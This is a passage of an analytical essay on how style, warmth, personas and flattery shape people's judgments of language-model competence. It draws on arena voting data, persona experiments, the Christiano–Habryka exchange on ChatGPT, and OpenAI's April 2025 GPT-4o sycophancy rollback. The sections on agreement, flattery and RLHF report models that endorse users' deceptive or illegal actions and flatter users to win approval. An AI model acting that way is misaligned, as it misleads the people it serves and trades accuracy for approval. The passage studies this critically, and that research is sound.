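|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

ArenaHard consists of 500 difficult prompts from the site, and an AI judge compared each answer with that of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. The win rate more than doubled, while the score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, fell slightly. The first two premises predict this pattern. But as Arena pointed out, no human voted on these models, so the experiment measured the preferences of an AI judge. ArenaHard results had closely tracked human rankings for earlier models, but they may not do so for models trained on data so similar to the test. MMLU is also a narrow measure, and some of the improvement on difficult prompts could be real skill that it does not cover.

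### Judging answers one cannot check

Goedecke argues more generally that if voters can no longer judge the content of answers, only style is left to decide the vote. Anyone could see that GPT-4 was better than GPT-3.5, because GPT-3.5 got confused and failed at problems that the voter understood. Comparing two models that both know more than the voter is much harder. When he asked the arena about Lord Cornwallis's policies in British-ruled India, he received two detailed answers that broadly agreed but emphasized different motives, and he could not tell which was better.

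This predicts that style should count for more as models improve. In the French data, however, bold text was associated with 20.3% higher odds of winning in contests between low-rated models and only 13.5% higher odds between high-rated ones. Lists had a positive association with winning among low-rated models and a negative one among high-rated models, but headers mattered slightly more among high-rated models. The test is imperfect because Zilinskas and colleagues sorted the models by the same votes they were trying to explain.

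The argument also implies that style should count for more on harder questions, but the evidence for this is mixed. On LMSYS's hard prompts, style control moved GPT-4o-mini down seven places, compared with five on all prompts. But it moved Grok-2-mini down eight places on hard prompts, compared with twelve on all prompts. Technical questions may even reduce the influence of style. Maia Polo, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Human and LLM Judgments*, found that people favored long and engaging answers more than AI judges did, but found no significant difference on technical questions. Style could still have swayed both people and AI judges on those questions, and the smaller sample of technical questions made a difference harder to detect.

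Voters do seem able to recognize substance in some kinds of work. Jung and colleagues found that none of Anthropic's eight Claude models ranked in the top 20 overall, but three ranked in the top five for processing and analyzing data. An AI system that examined the winning answers attributed their success mainly to correctness and precision. Someone who asks for a table in a certain form can often see at once whether the columns are right, but can't check an essay on colonial policy as easily.

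In mathematics, by contrast, voters made mistakes on discounts, taxes and square roots, which most adults could check with a calculator. This suggests that voters often do not check answers even when they could. A lack of effort can affect judgments of weak models as well as strong ones, and an evaluator can do more about it than about a lack of knowledge.

If knowledge is the main limit, experts should judge much better than novices. The little direct evidence on this is mixed. Wu and Aji's *Style Over Substance* gave deliberately flawed answers to crowd workers, experts and AI judges, and reported a worrying bias in the ratings of answers with factual errors. The students who judged programs in Wen and colleagues' study were misled despite their technical training, and people who considered themselves knowledgeable did no better than others in Steyvers and colleagues' study. But the researchers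 and students who judged the Tülu models preferred the ones that scored higher on benchmarks. The clearest test would be to give experts and novices the same answers in different styles, which none of these studies did. Until someone does that with current models, the claim that voters can judge only style is plausible for specialized questions but unsupported as a general description.

Goedecke adds that people judge a model differently when they use it for work. He recalls that users widely regarded Anthropic's Claude Sonnet models as the best for most of 2024, although the models did poorly on the leaderboard. A programmer fixing a bug soon learns whether an answer works, however well it reads. This is an observation about a community of programmers, not a measurement, but it fits the arena's results on data processing.

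### What evaluators can change

Zilinskas and colleagues recommend publishing the raw and adjusted rankings side by side. If a model ranks 47th in one and first in the other, its position depends on how much credit a reader thinks presentation deserves. Neither ranking should be labeled true quality, because an adjustment for length also removes credit for completeness. Jung and colleagues propose letting users weight the prompt categories themselves, because about 30% of the prompts in their data were about software development, and votes on those prompts are of little use to a company building a history tutor.

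Replacing human voters with AI judges does not solve the problem. *Style Outweighs Substance* reports that AI judges' preferences do not correlate with concrete measures of alignment. Maia Polo and colleagues found that AI judges favored bold text more, and length less, than people did, so switching to AI judges would replace one set of stylistic preferences with another.

Giving voters more time and more material is promising but largely untested. In the French data, bold text was associated with 15.8% higher odds of winning when people voted after one exchange, but only 3.1% higher odds when they had continued the conversation. The association with vocabulary variety hardly changed. People may rely less on appearance once they have seen how a model handles a correction. But voters chose whether to continue, so those who did may have been more careful from the start or had different kinds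 of questions. An evaluator could settle this by assigning the number of exchanges at random. The programs in Wen and colleagues' experiment suggest that judges of difficult work need good tests or reliable sources as well as more time.

Evaluators can also mix in questions with known answers, without telling voters which they are, and measure how often voters accept wrong answers in each style (the false positive rate). If voters accepted 30% of wrong answers in plain text and 45% of the same answers with headings and bold type, the formatting would be making errors more convincing, even if it also helped readers of correct answers. If the two rates were equal and voters still preferred the formatted version, it would be much easier to defend their preference as a judgment about usefulness.

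## How persona, warmth and flattery affect judged competence

The assistant persona is usually polite, encouraging and inclined to agree. If people take those traits as signs of intelligence, tuning could raise perceived intelligence without changing what the model can do. Researchers have tested this mostly by giving one trained model different instructions about how to behave. The model itself stays the same, so any difference in people's ratings must come from what it writes.

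### Whether warmth spills over into competence

Psychologists often describe people as judging one another on two dimensions, warmth (how friendly and well-meaning someone seems) and competence (how able they seem). Susan Fiske and colleagues proposed this scheme in 2002 to explain stereotypes of social groups, and researchers now apply it to chatbots. If perceived warmth raises perceived competence, a friendlier chatbot will also seem cleverer.

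Mao and colleagues found that people who thought an assistant was intelligent also tended to think it was benevolent. This correlation can't establish whether warmth affects judged competence, because some people may give high ratings on everything. Testing that requires an experiment that varies the assistant's warmth and measures whether its competence ratings change.

In *Watching AI Think*, Cox, Martin-Lise and colleagues (2026) came close to this design. They asked 234 people in the United States to tell a chatbot based on OpenAI's GPT-4o about a habit they wanted to change and a situation that had upset them. The chatbot gave short advice on each. Before the advice, two of the three groups saw for five seconds a panel showing the chatbot's "thinking", which stressed empathy in one version and expertise in the other. The panel's text was a separate statement of good intentions, not the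 reasoning behind the advice, and the same prompt generated the advice for every group.

In *Effects of Personality- and Opinion-Alignment in Human-AI Interaction*, Eder, Lechner and Jakesch (2026) had 1,000 people in Britain talk with GPT-5 for three to five minutes about a topic such as space exploration or taxes on the rich. The model had instructions to be either extroverted or introverted. The table gives the average ratings from both experiments.

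| Change in the model's manner | Scale | Rated warmth | Rated competence |
|---|---|---|---|
| No visible thinking → supportive thinking | 1–7 | 4.01 → 4.71 | 5.19 → 5.29 |
| No visible thinking → expert thinking | 1–7 | 4.01 → 4.22 | 5.19 → 5.58 |
| Introverted → extroverted | 1–5 | 3.03 → 3.42 | 3.82 → 3.90 |

Supportive thinking and extroversion clearly raised warmth, but neither had a detectable effect on competence. Expert thinking had no statistically significant effect on competence either, although it raised a combined score for understanding and trust from 61.7 to 71.6 out of 100. Participants who saw expert thinking often called the chatbot competent or logical in their written comments, so a larger study might find an effect on competence.

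A few of Cox and colleagues' participants found the supportive thinking patronizing or fake, and others expected more sympathetic advice than they received. Such reactions could cancel out a spillover among people who welcomed the sympathy. In Eder and colleagues' study, introverts rated the introverted model as less competent than extroverts did. The researchers had not predicted this difference, which may have arisen because a quiet model left introverts to do more of the talking.

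### A fundraiser with eight personalities

*The Bots of Persuasion* (Genç, Niforatos and colleagues, 2026) found that a chatbot's personality changed how competent people rated it. In the experiment, 360 people in the EU and the UK chatted for three minutes with GPT-4o, which played Alex, a fundraiser for a fictional wildlife charity. Alex's eight versions combined an optimistic or pessimistic attitude, an authoritative or submissive stance, and rational or emotional reasoning.

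On a five-point scale, participants rated the rational versions of Alex 0.36 points more competent than the emotional ones, and the optimistic versions 0.37 points more competent than the pessimistic ones. The two effects did not detectably depend on each other, so an optimistic, rational Alex should score about 0.73 points above a pessimistic, emotional one, almost a fifth of the scale's range. But all three traits together explained only about 6% of the variation in ratings, which Genç and colleagues class as a small effect.

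Authority made no difference to rated competence. This result is weak, though, because only 59% of the 193 people in a separate check could tell whether their version of Alex was meant to be authoritative or submissive.

The versions also differed in content, not just phrasing. The rational versions argued from statistics, the emotional ones told personal stories, and all were told to invent realistic data or stories. The pessimistic versions were told never to mention hope, and the published example of a pessimistic prompt told Alex to believe that donations would not matter because it was too late.

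Participants rated Alex's competence on how well Alex informed people about the charity and did the job of representing it. A fundraiser who describes the cause as lost seems to be doing that job badly, so the lower rating may have been fair. Oddly, people tended to pledge slightly more of an imaginary €10 to the pessimistic versions, though the difference was borderline statistically significant.

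Participants also rated perceived risk, meaning the risk of using this particular chatbot rather than the dangers of AI in general. They answered three questions about whether using it could have negative consequences, whether one had to be cautious with it, and whether it was risky to interact with.

Rational reasoning lowered perceived risk by 0.41 points compared with emotional reasoning, but the effect depended on attitude. Perceived risk was lowest for the optimistic, rational versions and highest for the pessimistic, rational ones, so rational reasoning seems to have reassured people only when the message was optimistic.

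### Warmth and reliance

People might rely more on a friendly model without consciously rating it as more able. In *The Decision to Verify*, Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026) tested this with 199 people who answered six hard factual questions, such as which South American country has the second-highest plant biodiversity after Brazil. A chatbot based on GPT-4.1 offered an answer to each question, and half were wrong. Participants could check the chatbot's answers on the web or with other AI tools.

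The warm chatbot's first answers were the neutral chatbot's answers, rewritten to add praise for the question, emotional words and emojis without changing the facts. Participants accepted more of the wrong answers from the warm chatbot. The coefficient for warmth in the statistical model was 0.72, so the odds of accepting a wrong answer were about twice as high (e^0.72 ≈ 2.05). Someone with a 50% chance of accepting a wrong answer from the neutral chatbot would have about a 67% chance of accepting it from the warm one.

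Yazan and colleagues emphasize that this happened when the chatbot was wrong (p = 0.030), but their coefficient for right answers was almost the same, at 0.66, and only just missed statistical significance (p = 0.057). Warmth probably made people a little more willing to agree in general, though this is uncertain because the effect across all answers was not significant. Warmth did not detectably reduce people's accuracy when the chatbot was wrong, perhaps because many who rejected its answer picked another wrong one.

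Yazan, Verberne and Situmeang got a different result in a second experiment, reported in *Personalized to Persuade* (2026). They told 407 people in Britain about a flood barrier planned for a fictional city and the budget experts recommended to cover risks. GPT-5.4 then argued against the experts, using the same prepared arguments with everyone. Participants rated their confidence in the experts from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation, and the researchers counted a fall in confidence as persuasion.

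Greetings, praise and emojis made the assistant about 7 points less persuasive. Explaining the arguments through the participant's job or hobbies had a similar effect. An assistant that did both was about as persuasive as one that did neither. Warmth did not detectably change people's decisions. With each assistant, 54% to 60% of those who had first approved the experts' budget later rejected it.

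Warmth did not increase trust in the assistant's competence either. The plain, neutral assistant scored highest (5.09 out of 7, compared with 4.79 to 4.87 for the others), although the differences were small enough to be chance. The researchers suggest, but did not test, that the neutral assistant seemed cold but competent, which suits a question about flood risk, and that emojis may look unprofessional in such a discussion.

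### Seeming human

A persona can change how human a model seems far more than these experiments changed how competent it seemed. In *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, Jones and Bergen (2025) had people chat for five minutes with a person and a program at the same time and then say which was the person. Participants picked OpenAI's GPT-4.5 as the human 73% of the time when it was told to adopt a humanlike persona, and Meta's Llama 3.1 405B 56% of the time with the same instructions. They picked both models far less often without those instructions.

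GPT-4o, used as a baseline, won only 21% of the time, while ELIZA, a simple rule-based program from the 1960s, won 23%. Seeming human is therefore a poor guide to ability, since GPT-4o can write software and explain a proof, and ELIZA mostly rephrases what the user has typed. The usual assistant persona may even hurt a model's win rate in this test, because few people answer a stranger's casual message with a tidy, helpful explanation.

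In an earlier test, participants judged GPT-4 to be human 54% of the time and real people to be human 67% of the time. After studying how participants had decided, Jones and Bergen (2024) concluded in *People cannot distinguish GPT-4 from a human in a Turing test* that style and social and emotional cues mattered more than intelligence in the usual sense. Similarly, Mao and colleagues found a weak correlation between an assistant's human-likeness and people's belief in its ability. A persona that makes a model pass as human therefore doesn't necessarily make it seem intelligent.

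Seeming human in conversation also differs from behaving as people do. *Post-training makes large language models less human-like* tests how closely models match human behavior, using almost 26 million responses from about 208,000 participants in psychology experiments. For each response, the researchers measured the probability a model assigned to the participant's actual choice.

The base models had a small advantage over their instruction-tuned versions, averaging 0.11 standard deviations. In Alibaba's Qwen models the gap grew with each generation, from 0.02 in Qwen2 to 0.16 in Qwen3.5, although the base models kept improving. The gap was largest for experiments on language and reasoning. People often reason by rules of thumb and make predictable mistakes. Training a model to give correct answers may remove those mistakes from its predictions.

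The researchers also gave models details about each participant, such as age, nationality and education, but this changed the accuracy of the predictions by at most 0.02 standard deviations. These prompts supplied facts about an individual, whereas Jones and Bergen's prompt asked for a manner of speaking. Still, the two results suggest that it is much easier to prompt a model to sound like a person than to choose as a particular person would.

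### Agreement and flattery

Agreeing with people raises their opinion of a model's competence more reliably than being friendly does. Eder and colleagues also instructed their model to argue for or against a proposal. The more a participant already favored the proposal, the more competent they found the model that defended it (a correlation of 0.23), and opponents similarly found the model that argued against it more competent. Participants also found a model that shared their view warmer and more trustworthy.

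This is only partly an effect of manner, because the two models made different arguments and people may sincerely have thought their own side's were better. But participants misjudged how much the models influenced them. They rated the models that agreed with them as more persuasive, while the models that disagreed with them changed their opinions more.

Sycophancy is agreement or flattery at the expense of accuracy. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, found that 11 leading models endorsed users' actions 49% more often than people did, even when the actions involved deception or breaking the law. In their three experiments with 2,405 participants, a single conversation with a sycophantic model made people less willing to take responsibility in a conflict or repair it.

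In the paper's 2025 preprint, participants rated sycophantic answers 9% higher in quality on average than non-sycophantic ones, both when they considered hypothetical cases and when they talked with a model directly. They also had more confidence in the sycophantic model's capability and reliability, and thought it was more moral.

These results are the most direct evidence that a trait tuning can instill makes a model seem more capable without improving its capability. Personal conflicts rarely have a clearly correct answer, so users who were told they were right may have had no reason to doubt it. But a model that sides with whoever is asking could impress both parties to a quarrel, even though it can't have given both of them good advice.

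### How training amplifies agreement

Prompts can make a model flatter people, but developers seldom ask for flattery. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, explain how RLHF can amplify a taste for agreement that the reward model has picked up from raters. In the ideal case, RLHF changes the probability of each answer according to the rule

new probability ∝ old probability × e^(k × reward),

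where k measures how strongly the training pursues the reward.

Suppose a user states a false belief, and the model agrees with it in 30% of its answers before RLHF. If the reward model gives agreeing answers one unit more than correcting ones and k is 1, the share of agreeing answers becomes

0.3e / (0.3e + 0.7) ≈ 54%.

With k at 2, it becomes 76%. If the reward model scored both kinds of answer equally, the share would stay at 30%.

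The effect also depends on how often the model agrees before RLHF. A model that agreed only 1% of the time would rise to just 2.7% with k at 1, so RLHF has little sycophancy to amplify in a model that is sure of its facts. Strong training can increase sycophancy even if correcting answers score better on average, because the exponential gives great weight to the highest scores, and a few agreeing answers may have very high rewards.

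Shapira and colleagues also ran computational experiments. Agreement often earned higher rewards, and the model's behavior shifted in every setup they tried. They propose subtracting a penalty for agreement from the reward, just large enough to stop sycophancy from rising. Their rule for predicting the change assumes a perfect optimizer. Real training only approximates one, so the rule predicts the direction of the change better than its size.

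### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, and withdrew it within days because it was too sycophantic. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

OpenAI made several changes to the training, including adding a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. In its early assessment, OpenAI said the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It noted that user feedback can favor agreeable answers.

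Before the release, the new version generally did well on OpenAI's standard tests, which cover mathematics, programming and conversation. OpenAI also ran an A/B test, in which different users get different versions. Such tests track thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, choices between two answers and how much people use the product. The small number of users who got the new version seemed to like it.

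Some of the in-house experts who talk with each model before its release objected that this one's behavior "felt" slightly off. Some worried about its tone and style, but the hands-on testing did not explicitly identify sycophancy, and OpenAI had no test for it in its release process. The company gave the users' approval more weight than the experts' unease, a decision it later called "the wrong call".

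The update reached all users on Friday, April 25. By Sunday, usage and feedback had made the problem clear. OpenAI changed the model's instructions that night and began restoring the old version on Monday. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company said it had relied too much on short-term feedback and that the answers had become "overly supportive but disingenuous". It later said it would test for sycophancy before releases and treat personality problems as a reason to delay a release.

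The episode is good evidence that users can approve of a change that makes a model worse, and that ordinary capability tests can miss it. It is weaker evidence about perceived intelligence, because OpenAI published no figures from the tests and its account covers whether users liked the model, not whether they thought it was more capable. User feedback also helped expose the problem within two days of the full release, so many users evidently weren't fooled, though milder flattery might have lasted longer.

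### What prompted personas can show about trained ones

Changing only the prompt leaves the model's underlying ability fixed, so these experiments can show that manner alone affects how people judge a model. They are much weaker evidence of how far alignment fine-tuning changes those judgments, because every model given a persona had already been fine-tuned this way. Participants in the two experiments by Yazan and colleagues rated even the neutral chatbots 4.78 and 4.49 out of 7 for warmth, above the midpoint of 4, so the experiments compared a fairly warm assistant with a warmer one. If most of the gain in perceived competence comes from the change from rambling text to a courteous answer, these experiments would have missed it.

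Prompts also depend on researchers' guesses about what people respond to. RLHF optimizes directly for approval, so it may produce a more effective manner than a researcher would describe in a prompt. But some prompts specify extreme personas that no developer would want in a general assistant, such as a fundraiser who sobs about dead animals.

A better test would separate manner from content in both a base model and the assistant tuned from it. Both would answer the same questions with known answers, and the base model would see enough solved examples to give usable replies. Editors would then write two versions of every reply, one plain and one in the assistant's voice, without changing any claim. People would read a set of replies, rate the model's competence and predict its score on the next 20 questions. If their ratings and predictions depended on the voice, regardless of which model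 supplied the content, the persona would be responsible for the difference.

Even that experiment would leave out the effect that teaching a model a new manner can have on its answers. In *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable*, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) trained models on responses rewritten to be warmer. The instructions for rewriting were to add empathy, reassurance and the language of a trusted friend, keep every factual detail the same, and avoid emojis and much extra length. The training was therefore meant to teach only a manner, but the models became less accurate and more sycophantic.

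This counts against premise 1, that tuning barely changes measured capability, at least when developers train for a very warm persona. It also means that warmth could widen the gap between perceived intelligence and capability without making a model seem any cleverer, if people rate the warm model as highly as the original while it gets more answers wrong.

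## ChatGPT in 2022: an inflated impression or a late correction

When people's opinion of a model rises faster than its test scores, they may be starting to overrate it or correcting an earlier underestimate. Suppose a model can do 60% of some set of office tasks. People who guessed 30% before trying a tuned version and 55% afterwards have become more accurate, even if tuning didn't improve the model's ability. People whose guess rises from 60% to 85% have been misled. People whose guess rises from 30% to 85% have replaced an underestimate with an overestimate almost as large.

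The release of ChatGPT on November 30, 2022 is the best-known case because public attention grew quickly. OpenAI called it a "research preview". According to an account that Willison (2023) quoted, some employees bet on how many people would use it in the first week, and the highest guess was 100,000. OpenAI's president reported a million users within five days, and analysts at the bank UBS estimated 100 million monthly users by January. These figures measure interest rather than perceived intelligence, but few people would have kept using a chatbot that seemed unintelligent.

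### What had changed since GPT-3

ChatGPT's success puzzled the people who built it. Heaven (2023) interviewed four of them in *The inside story of how ChatGPT was built*. Jan Leike said, "It's not a fundamentally more capable model than what we had previously." John Schulman said its benchmark results did not differ substantially from its predecessors' but it was easier to access and use.

They were comparing ChatGPT with models that OpenAI had offered to developers earlier in 2022, not with the GPT-3 of 2020. Most of the public had used neither, so they met more than two years of changes at once:

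| Change since GPT-3 | When outsiders could use it | Alignment fine-tuning? |
|---|---|---|
| Tuning to follow instructions | January 2022, as the default for developers | Yes |
| A stronger base model, GPT-3.5 | March 2022 | No |
| RLHF applied to GPT-3.5 | Late November 2022 | Yes |
| Training on conversations | November 30, 2022 | Yes |
| A free chat website | November 30, 2022 | No |

The chat format therefore has two parts, and only the first, teaching a model to hold a conversation, is alignment fine-tuning. The second is putting a text box on a free website. To teach the model conversation, trainers wrote dialogues in which they played both the user and the assistant, according to OpenAI's launch post (2022). OpenAI mixed these with its older instruction data, recast as dialogue, and then applied RLHF. Liam Fedus, another of Heaven's interviewees, said the conversational data had made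 a big difference.

Two examples in OpenAI's launch post show why people could have been right to think better of ChatGPT and also too impressed by it. When asked about Christopher Columbus coming to the US in 2015, InstructGPT accepted the premise and wrote that he was very excited to be there. ChatGPT pointed out that he had died in 1506, which gave readers who compared the two answers a good reason to think more of it.

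In the other example, a programmer asks why an error never surfaces. ChatGPT suggests that a channel, which passes data between parts of the program, is never closed, and offers a line of code to close it. But the programmer's code already closes the channel. The suggested line also miscapitalizes the channel's name, so the program would not compile. ChatGPT presented this only as a possible cause, but to anyone who doesn't know the programming language, the exchange looks like competent help. OpenAI warned that the model sometimes wrote plausible but wrong answers. It also said the model was too wordy, partly because trainers preferred longer answers that looked more thorough.

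### The exchange between Habryka and Christiano

Paul Christiano (2023), who had led early work on RLHF at OpenAI, defended that work in a January post on the Alignment Forum, a site for technical discussion of AI safety. One of his arguments was that RLHF had so far made little commercial difference, since training on good examples achieved almost as much. Oliver Habryka, who runs the related forum LessWrong, replied that this was hard to reconcile with ChatGPT, where "approximately the only difference from GPT-3 was the presence of RLHF".

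Habryka did not think that someone else would inevitably have built the same thing, because a long time had passed since GPT-3 and the only other leading lab with its own RLHF system was Anthropic, founded by former OpenAI employees. He also guessed, wrongly, that OpenAI had made no major updates to GPT-3 in the meantime. As Christiano pointed out, GPT-3.5 was a new and stronger base model. OpenAI's naming made the mistake easy. Developers had used text-davinci-002, a GPT-3.5 model, for months before OpenAI disclosed that it was no longer GPT-3.

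Christiano attributed ChatGPT's impact to "a big mismatch between people's perceptions of LM abilities and reality". He wrote that people had not noticed the progress since GPT-3, or even how good GPT-3 was. Then anyone could easily try a model trained to talk directly with its users, and word spread. He thought this gap would have closed soon anyway, probably when GPT-4 came out, and that supervised training on good dialogues would have had a very similar effect to RLHF.

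Schulman's later account mostly supports Christiano on the last point. Dwarkesh Patel asked him whether an outsider could have made ChatGPT with OpenAI's public fine-tuning service. Schulman said that someone with access to GPT-3.5 could have come "pretty close" through several rounds of supervised training in which people edited the model's own answers. He said one round on purely human-written data would not have been enough, and the repeated version looked a bit more like reinforcement learning. He also said that a chat interface on text-davinci-003, the RLHF model OpenAI had released a few days before ChatGPT, would have come fairly close, although that model was less accurate about its own limits.

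Even if Christiano was right about RLHF, alignment fine-tuning could still have been essential, because supervised training on dialogues is also alignment fine-tuning. The two men mainly disagreed about which kind of tuning mattered. Christiano's main evidence was that text-davinci-003 seemed only modestly better than text-davinci-002, which had not been through RLHF. But OpenAI had trained text-davinci-002 partly on model outputs that labelers had given the top score, so it had already learned from human approval. The comparison therefore can't show how the public would have received a model without any such training.

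The New York Times' *The Secret Ingredient of ChatGPT Is Human Advice* describes a comparison that supports Habryka's view. Two weeks before ChatGPT appeared, Meta released Galactica, a chatbot based on the same basic technology but without OpenAI's tuning from human feedback. Users complained that it made up historical events, and Meta withdrew it. The two chatbots also had different base models and developers, so the contrast is only suggestive. Habryka later also cited Microsoft's erratic Bing chatbot "Sydney", which he believed had not had RLHF. Others in the discussion attributed its behavior to poor training data.

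The timing of the correction is also uncertain. According to Schulman, GPT-4 had finished training in August 2022, and OpenAI released it in March 2023, about three and a half months after ChatGPT. Its score on a simulated bar exam, around the top 10% of test takers, would have attracted attention even without ChatGPT. But without a product that anyone could try, the public might have taken much longer to change its mind. *The inside story of ChatGPT* (Kahn, 2023) compares ChatGPT with Netscape Navigator, which introduced most people to the internet in 1994, although web browsers had existed since 1990.

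Christiano argued that if developers had held RLHF back, people would have kept underrating AI, and correcting that mistake late would have brought a more sudden and dangerous rush of progress. On this view, an early rise in perceived intelligence can do some good if people were underrating the technology.

### The ten-billion-dollar estimate

Habryka also guessed that ChatGPT led to roughly $10 billion of added investment in AI by setting off a race between Google and Microsoft and raising OpenAI's valuation. That investment wouldn't show whether people were judging the model correctly. Investors could have acted because they finally understood what AI could do, because a fluent chatbot had fooled them, or because a competitor had already invested.

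Habryka put total AI investment in 2023 at $200 billion to $500 billion, counting spending within large technology companies. The added share is then

10 / 500 = 2% to 10 / 200 = 5%.

Christiano had at first thought the $10 billion figure unreasonable. Many other causes, such as Google's decisions and the original GPT-3, had an equal claim to credit, and he thought effects of this size would add up to far more than the total variation in investment. Once he saw how broadly Habryka was counting, he said he could probably agree with 2–5%. He also corrected his objection, noting that for independent influences it is the squares that add up. If investment typically varies by $100 billion, there is room for 100 independent influences of $10 billion each, since 100 × 10² = 100².

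They then estimated how the investment would affect AI timelines, meaning forecasts of when AI will match people at most intellectual work. Christiano guessed that raising total investment by 2–5% would bring that date forward by one or two weeks, or by less than a week if the increase lasted only a year. He guessed one to four weeks for the release of ChatGPT as a whole.

Habryka guessed 8 to 16 weeks. He thought much of the new money would go directly into building general AI, making it three to five times as effective as ordinary AI investment. Multiplying Christiano's one or two weeks by three to five gives 3 to 10 weeks. Habryka attributed the rest of his figure to further investment that the first wave would attract and to a small chance that the race between companies would matter enormously. He said he had "huge uncertainty" about how much more effective such money was.

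Another participant thought Habryka's totals were too high and guessed the large companies would spend about $50 billion between them, not $100 billion to $400 billion. Adding Habryka's $100 billion for startups brings the total to $150 billion, and $10 billion is about 7% of that. But Habryka raised his estimate of ChatGPT's impact by half when he saw the UBS figure for its users.

Christiano thought the gap would soon have closed anyway, which also changes how to interpret the $10 billion. If GPT-4 would have persuaded the same investors, ChatGPT only brought their spending forward by a few months. Christiano therefore preferred to ask how much spending had moved forward, and by how long. Neither man had data to answer this. Their estimates mainly show that they differed by a factor of about four to eight on how much the release affected timelines, but agreed that it had changed public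 opinion a great deal.

### Evidence that could tell inflation from correction

People who had used earlier models are the closest thing to a control group, because they already had some idea of what the technology could do. In an online discussion after the release, one wrote that ChatGPT had not changed their forecast for general AI much, since they had seen other language models, but had made an early arrival feel "a lot more real". Another had barely changed their forecast for general AI but now expected narrower systems to disrupt schools and many industries sooner. A third understood that GPT-3 could already do nearly everything ChatGPT did, with more careful prompting.

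If these users had judged the earlier models correctly, much of the public was catching up with them. But a forecast can stay unchanged and still be wrong, and people who discuss AI forecasts for pleasure may have thought highly of language models for other reasons.

Experienced users also disagreed about how much had changed. One who had used OpenAI's models most days for about a year noticed a great improvement from GPT-3 to text-davinci-002, but a much less clear one from text-davinci-002 to text-davinci-003. The first step combined a better base model with instruction tuning, so it doesn't show what tuning alone achieved. Another user had found text-davinci-002 unimpressive in small, informal Turing tests, but felt on the day of ChatGPT's release that ChatGPT was far better at conversation. This user admitted that poor prompting might have caused the earlier results.

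OpenAI's comparison of GPT-3 and InstructGPT is better evidence because it used many judgments. Giving GPT-3 a good prompt removed roughly half of InstructGPT's advantage, so a skilled user could probably already get much of what labelers liked from GPT-3, while ordinary users had not seen all it could do.

A direct test would need three measurements on the same set of tasks: what skilled users can get from the base model, what ordinary users get from the assistant, and what the public expects of each. Suppose skilled users complete 55 of 100 tasks with the base model, and ordinary users complete 60 with the assistant. One group then sees only the base model's raw answers to plain requests, and another sees only the assistant's. If the first group predicts 20 successes for a skilled user of the base model, and the second predicts 60 for an ordinary user of the assistant, tuning has corrected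 an underestimate. If the second group predicts 85, tuning has also inflated people's opinion of the model. Researchers can no longer collect the public's predictions from before November 2022, but they could run this test on a current base model and its assistant.

Participants in the test should also estimate how likely particular answers are to be right, because someone can underestimate the range of tasks a model can do and still trust its answers too much. Steyvers and colleagues found signs of such misplaced trust in GPT-3.5. People who came to ChatGPT in 2022 may therefore have been right to raise their opinion of what language models could do, while still believing their answers too often.

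Later events are a poor substitute for such a test. Three years after the release, Gary Marcus, a longtime critic of large language models, argued in *ChatGPT still isn't what it was cracked up to be* that ChatGPT had never lived up to its reputation and probably never would, because of recurring problems he considers inherent in the technology. But part of that reputation was a prediction that language models would soon improve greatly, and whether that prediction was right doesn't show whether people in 2022 believed too many of ChatGPT's answers.

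## How developers and forecasters read progress

Users have known what an assistant can do since 2022, and many judge progress by how smart a new model feels in the first few conversations. In a March 2025 passage that Willison (2025) quoted, the LessWrong writer Thane Ruthenis argued that these "vibe checks" are "easily gameable by making it have a better personality". Ruthenis guessed that Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.5.1 owed most of its popularity to its appealing character. Ruthenis had also admired the summaries from Deep Research, a tool that writes reports from web sources, because they seemed dense and intelligent, but that impression faded once Ruthenis noticed how poor most of the content was.

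The guess about Sonnet is doubtful because, as Goedecke recalls, programmers favored the Sonnet models for real work. In the persona experiments, friendliness alone also had little detectable effect on rated competence, though agreeing with the user had some effect. The Deep Research example is more useful because it suggests that a misleading first impression can wear off. Someone who tries the same hard problem on every new release will be harder to fool than someone who asks a few casual questions.

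### When GPT-5 replaced GPT-4o

On August 7, 2025, OpenAI released GPT-5 and removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT's menu. GPT-5 did better on OpenAI's tests of mathematics and programming, but many users complained that it was worse, and some asked for GPT-4o back. This looks like the reverse of Ruthenis's claim, with a less appealing personality making a more capable model seem less so, though personality was not the only thing that had changed.

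Some of the disappointment came from a fault at launch. GPT-5 in ChatGPT used a router to send easy questions to a fast model and hard ones to a slower model that reasoned before answering. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the next day that the router had failed for part of launch day, which made GPT-5 seem "way dumber". Users who got the fast model's answers to hard questions had good reason to rate them poorly. Subscribers also objected to tight limits on the reasoning model, a complaint about access rather than ability.

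People still wanted GPT-4o after OpenAI had fixed the router, so the router fault can't explain that demand. Altman admitted that OpenAI had underestimated how much some of GPT-4o's qualities mattered to people. The company restored the model for paying subscribers within days and made GPT-5 warmer about a week after its launch. But a person can miss a friendly model without thinking it was cleverer. Public complaints also come only from people annoyed enough to write, so we can't use them to estimate what share of the reaction concerned personality, the router fault or real ability. The episode is better evidence that users care about a model's manner than that they mistake that manner for intelligence.

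### Voters who became harder to please

People may also complain that a model has declined because their own standards have risen. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, tested this with voting records from Chatbot Arena, where voters can choose "both are bad" instead of picking an answer or a tie. They studied 1,260,967 votes from May 2023 to August 2024 in which both models were fixed versions, either dated releases that the vendor had promised not to change or open models with published weights. They excluded names such as "gemini-pro", which can point to a different model without notice. Voting was blind, so a model's reputation could not affect the vote.

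The researchers compared each pair of models only with itself over time. The share of "both are bad" votes rose by 1.71 percentage points a month and averaged 17.1% over the whole period. It rose for all 14 pairs that had at least 50 votes both in May–October 2023 and in February–August 2024, from 15.5% to 23.3% on average.

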